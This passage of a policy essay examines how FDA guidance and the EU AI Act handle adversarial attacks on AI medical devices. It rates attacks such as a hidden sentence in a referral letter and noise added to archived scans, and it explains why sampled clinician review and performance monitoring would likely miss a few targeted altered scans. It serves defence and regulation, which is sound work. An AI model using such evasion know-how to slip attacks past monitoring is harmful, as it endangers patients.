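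### Rating exploitability instead of probability

The FDA's guidance on what device makers should submit about security, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), takes the view that past data and modelling cannot show how likely a cyberattack is. It recommends that makers instead assess exploitability before and after adding safeguards. Al-Faruque's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (2026) reports that the FDA issued this version in February 2026 to match a new rule on quality systems. The recommendations are not binding, though Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) advises companies to check their practices against them.

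One common way to rate exploitability is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In 2020 the FDA accepted a method that MITRE had developed for applying it to medical devices. Version 3.1 of the system calculates

exploitability = 8.22 × V × C × P × U.

V depends on the attacker's route and ranges from 0.2 for physical contact to 0.85 for the internet. C is 0.77 if the attack is simple and 0.44 if it is complex. P is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account on the system and lower if they need one. U is 0.85 if the attack works without another person's help and 0.62 otherwise. The highest possible score is 3.9. Here is how one might rate three attacks that researchers have described.

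| Attack | V | C | P | U | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sentence in a referral letter sent online | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 3.9 |
| Faint noise added to a scan in the hospital's archive | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| Electrical pulses at an ECG sensor | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.5 |

The ranking is sensible, and it makes sense for a maker with a limited budget to start with the letter. But the score mostly reflects how easily an attacker can reach the device. The letter gets the maximum score whether its hidden sentences work every time or once in 250 attempts, because the scoring system was designed for coding flaws, and an attack on a coding flaw usually either works or doesn't. The score also doesn't account for motive. A clinic that profits from a positive result already has access to the camera and needs no special skill to choose a favorable angle.

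Attacks are likely to become easier to develop, so a manufacturer that rates the weakness only once, before the device goes on sale, will eventually rely on an outdated rating.

### What the FDA's draft recommends against model evasion

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists model evasion, its term for attacks with adversarial inputs, alongside other security threats such as poisoned training data and stolen models. The agency suggests that makers consider countering model evasion with adversarial training and strict checks that inputs match expected patterns. It warns that adversarial training can reduce accuracy and recommends that makers explain in their submission how they manage the trade-off.

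The draft names fuzz testing and penetration testing as a minimum. Fuzz testing feeds a program large amounts of malformed data to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. It is good at finding coding errors but may miss an adversarial scan, which can be a valid file. In penetration testing, experts try to break into the system. They would find adversarial inputs only if the maker asked them to attack the model as well as the network, which the draft does not specify. It does recommend that makers explain why their tests suit the risks of their particular model, which gives an FDA reviewer a reason to ask for more.

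The draft sets no minimum accuracy under attack. This is understandable because the right level depends on the device and on what an attacker could change. But it means two makers could test against attackers of very different strength and both follow the guidance. Hospitals may also never learn the results, because the agency's list of items for a device's public summary includes the model's limitations but not its accuracy under attack.

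The FDA also acknowledges in the draft that "it may not be possible to completely control risks" through development and testing before a device goes on sale. This statement comes from the section on monitoring and concerns devices whose performance changes because their surroundings change, not devices under attack. But if testing cannot cover ordinary changes in patients and equipment, it is even less likely to cover changes that an attacker has designed to evade it.

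The document was apparently still a draft in early December 2026. The FDA received 46 comments on it, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, and the two main associations of US device makers asked the agency to align the document with its other AI guidance. The document's security section refers makers to 2023 cybersecurity guidance that the FDA has since replaced twice.

Makers can also refer to AAMI CR515, a report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, a US standards body. The FDA recognised it in February 2026, which lets makers rely on it in a submission but does not require them to follow it. Following the report could not prove that a model has no adversarial inputs.

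### A duty to patch what nobody can patch

Some security requirements are binding in the United States. Congress enacted Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, as Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) explains. The section applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. Most of the devices discussed so far would qualify. Their makers must have a plan for handling vulnerabilities found after sale, give the FDA a list of the software components, and provide updates and patches.

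On a strict reading, no maker could comply. In 2020, CERT/CC described the weakness in trained models and knew of no complete solution, so every maker is selling a product with a known vulnerability that it cannot fully fix.

The wording of the statute makes this reading unlikely. Makers must issue patches on a regular schedule for "known unacceptable vulnerabilities", and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause "uncontrolled risks". In its 2016 guidance on devices already in use, the FDA calls a risk controlled when the residual risk of harm to patients is acceptably low, and uncontrolled when inadequate safeguards leave it unacceptably high. A maker may therefore leave a vulnerability in place if other safeguards make harm sufficiently unlikely or mild. The duty to patch depends on how the maker and the FDA judge the residual risk.

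That judgement could change suddenly if researchers published a noise pattern that makes an authorized chest X-ray program miss collapsed lungs. The general weakness was already known, but anyone with access to an image archive could now exploit it in this product. If the risk became uncontrolled, the maker could avoid a formal report to the FDA under the 2016 guidance only by meeting several conditions, including warning customers within 30 days and distributing a fix within 60.

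Sixty days is a reasonable time to correct a coding error. Retraining a model on the published pattern may take longer, because the maker has to check that the new version is still accurate for ordinary patients and may need the FDA's permission to release it. The new version will have a different decision boundary, so it will misclassify some inputs that the old one got right. A hospital could reduce the risk sooner by setting radiologists a short deadline for reading every chest X-ray. This would not fix the model's weakness, but it might make the risk acceptable again.

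The list of components helps hospitals find versions with known flaws. But adversarial inputs do not depend on a faulty version, so a device can still be easy to fool when none of its listed components has a known vulnerability.

### European law on adversarial examples

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Safeguards must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for adversarial examples. Most AI-enabled medical devices count as high-risk because an independent body has to assess them before sale.

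Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, so makers do not have to make adversarial examples impossible. Article 9 requires the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, to be acceptable. In this respect the Act resembles ISO 14971. On disclosure, the Act goes further than the FDA's draft guidance. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the maker has tested and that users can expect. A hospital in the EU should therefore be able to see some information that an American maker might give only to the FDA.

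The reference to unauthorised third parties fits an intruder in an image archive better than a clinic that chooses a misleading camera angle, because the clinic is an authorised user of the device. The general duty therefore seems aimed at outsiders. However, the later list of measures is not limited to unauthorised third parties, so a maker would be unwise to ignore cheating by customers.

These obligations do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set a date of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but amendments agreed in 2026 moved it to 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems should not apply directly to medical devices. The Commission could instead bring similar requirements into device law. Supporters argue that this would spare makers two overlapping assessments. The drawback is that, unlike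 Article 15 of the Act, the Medical Device Regulation does not mention adversarial examples. The regulation requires only that makers develop software according to the state of the art, taking information security into account, so they must work out what that means for a trained model.

### The FDA's risk grid for generative devices

The FDA's existing approach is least suited to devices that write text or hold conversations. In its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asks 26 questions about them. The paper is not guidance, and the FDA leaves open whether the paper's ideas would need new legal powers.

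The FDA describes a grid that plots how independently the software acts against how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving information, to directing someone to act, to taking action under a clinician's supervision or alone. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, gives some of the agency's examples.

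| What the software does | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether chest pain needs emergency care, or how to adjust background insulin |
| Acts on its own | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make advice count as less directive. The FDA is also considering whether software for patients should rank higher on the second axis, because patients may be less able to recognise a wrong answer. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the agency may do the same for measurements and signal processing, which users often cannot check. This fits the evidence that clinician review protects patients mainly when the reviewer has information the attack did not affect.

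Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid with ISO 14971. As software becomes more independent, fewer people check its outputs, so the probability that a wrong output causes harm, which corresponds to P2, goes up. Neither axis covers P1, the chance that the output is wrong, or how easily an outsider could make it wrong. A drafting program that reads only the current scan and one that also reads letters from outside the hospital could have the same place on the grid, although the second is much easier to attack. The grid needs an exploitability rating beside it.

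The agency suggests ten groups of tests, one of which checks whether the device stays within its intended use when people try prompt injection, adversarial prompts or emotional manipulation. A device that refuses too many legitimate requests would also fail, so a maker could not pass by having the device refuse every request.

Makers can lower a device's risk by limiting what the model decides. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, follows up with patients between visits. Innolitics describes it as a conversational system wrapped around a fixed clinical protocol. If a patient manipulated the conversation, the protocol's rules would still apply. The FDA apparently does not count UpDoc as a generative device, since MedTech Dive reported in September that the agency had not authorized any.

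### Too many inputs to test

The FDA comes close to accepting premise 2 for generative AI devices. Evaluators have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as writing that, for generative devices, the range of both "may be too large for such testing to be practical". The FDA contrasts these devices with software that has bounded inputs, but a program that reads X-rays also has far more possible inputs than anyone could test, even if its output is a single yes or no. Sampling has worked reasonably well for such programs because ordinary patients resemble the sample, but an attacker can choose inputs that don't.

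The FDA's alternative is to assess a device somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, who also qualify without being tested on every possible case. The maker would first run standard tests of the device's knowledge and safe behaviour, then confirm the results with real cases, for example by running the device silently alongside clinicians.

The comparison with doctors has a weakness when it comes to attacks. An examination works partly because a doctor who does well on a sample of cases rarely fails badly on similar ones. In the image experiments, however, highly accurate models failed on nearly identical scans. Every copy of a device also shares the same errors, whereas doctors differ from one another. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, raises a related concern in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It wants the FDA to test specific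 tasks and avoid claims of general "competency", which could suggest that a system has human-like abilities.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors the device more closely afterwards. For this monitoring, it suggests repeating the original tests periodically, having clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watching for a decline in performance.

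Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of the model on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring continues as the model and its patients change, and it can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics would benefit from a faster route to market, but its argument has merit, especially for a device built on another company's model, which that company may update without asking the device maker. According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association has similarly suggested that detailed monitoring plans could speed up clearance for AI-enabled devices in general.

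The main argument against the trade is that patients bear the uncertainty while the evidence comes in, and the monitoring may be weaker than promised. If makers got the lighter review and then resisted the monitoring, patients would have less protection both before and after a device reached the market. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the FDA's interest in monitoring but told MedTech Dive that present standards are too loose and that vendors do not always keep their products working well. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies to report on their own devices. The agency notes in its January 2025 draft that it generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices that go through the 510(k) route, as nearly all AI-enabled devices do. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has opposed prescriptive new monitoring requirements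 for AI-enabled devices and prefers existing quality rules, according to MedTech Dive.

It is unclear whether the FDA will go ahead. Lenz points out that the agency has offered in guidance on other devices to accept later data in place of earlier certainty, but has been reluctant to do so in practice. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*, written by lawyers, argues that the whole approach would almost certainly need a change in the law.

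The FDA had received more than 500 comments when RAPS published *GenAI*, an article on the competing advice in them. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) notes that they came from patients and healthcare providers as well as companies. The Chamber of Commerce supports the grid but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on it. It also warns that if requirements rise sharply from one part of the grid to the next, makers will design products to fall just inside the easier category. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not say how much evidence each part of the grid would require. The law firm thinks formal policy could be months or years away, because key guidance took several years to follow the agency's 2019 discussion paper on AI.

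### What monitoring would miss

The proposed monitoring suits gradual decline better than a targeted attack on a few patients. Take the hospital network with a million scans a year, ten of them altered, and suppose that software drafts a report on each. If clinicians review a random 1% of the reports, the chance that their sample includes even one of the ten is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%.

They would have to review about 67,000 reports for an even chance. They would also have to check each one against the original scan, because a report that wrongly describes a healthy lung can still read well.

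Watching for a decline in performance would not help either. If the software normally reports disease in 5% of scans, or about 50,000 a year, chance typically moves that total by about 200 in either direction, so ten missing cases would not be noticeable. Repeating the original tests would not help because the attacker has altered patients' scans, not the test set.

Makers could improve monitoring by comparing the software's reports with later biopsies and emergency admissions, which would focus the effort on patients for whom something went wrong. They could also keep the exact data the device received, along with a digital fingerprint the scanner made at the time, so that an investigator could tell an altered scan from an ordinary error. Hospitals would have to store more patient data for longer, which would create a privacy risk.

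A clinical study before sale would miss rare attacks too, since nobody is likely to attack the patients in it. Replacing part of such a study with monitoring therefore loses little protection against adversarial inputs. Postponing attack tests or dose limits would lose much more. Skilled testers can find many of a model's errors before any patient depends on it. A dose limit protects even the first patient attacked, whereas monitoring can at best protect later patients.
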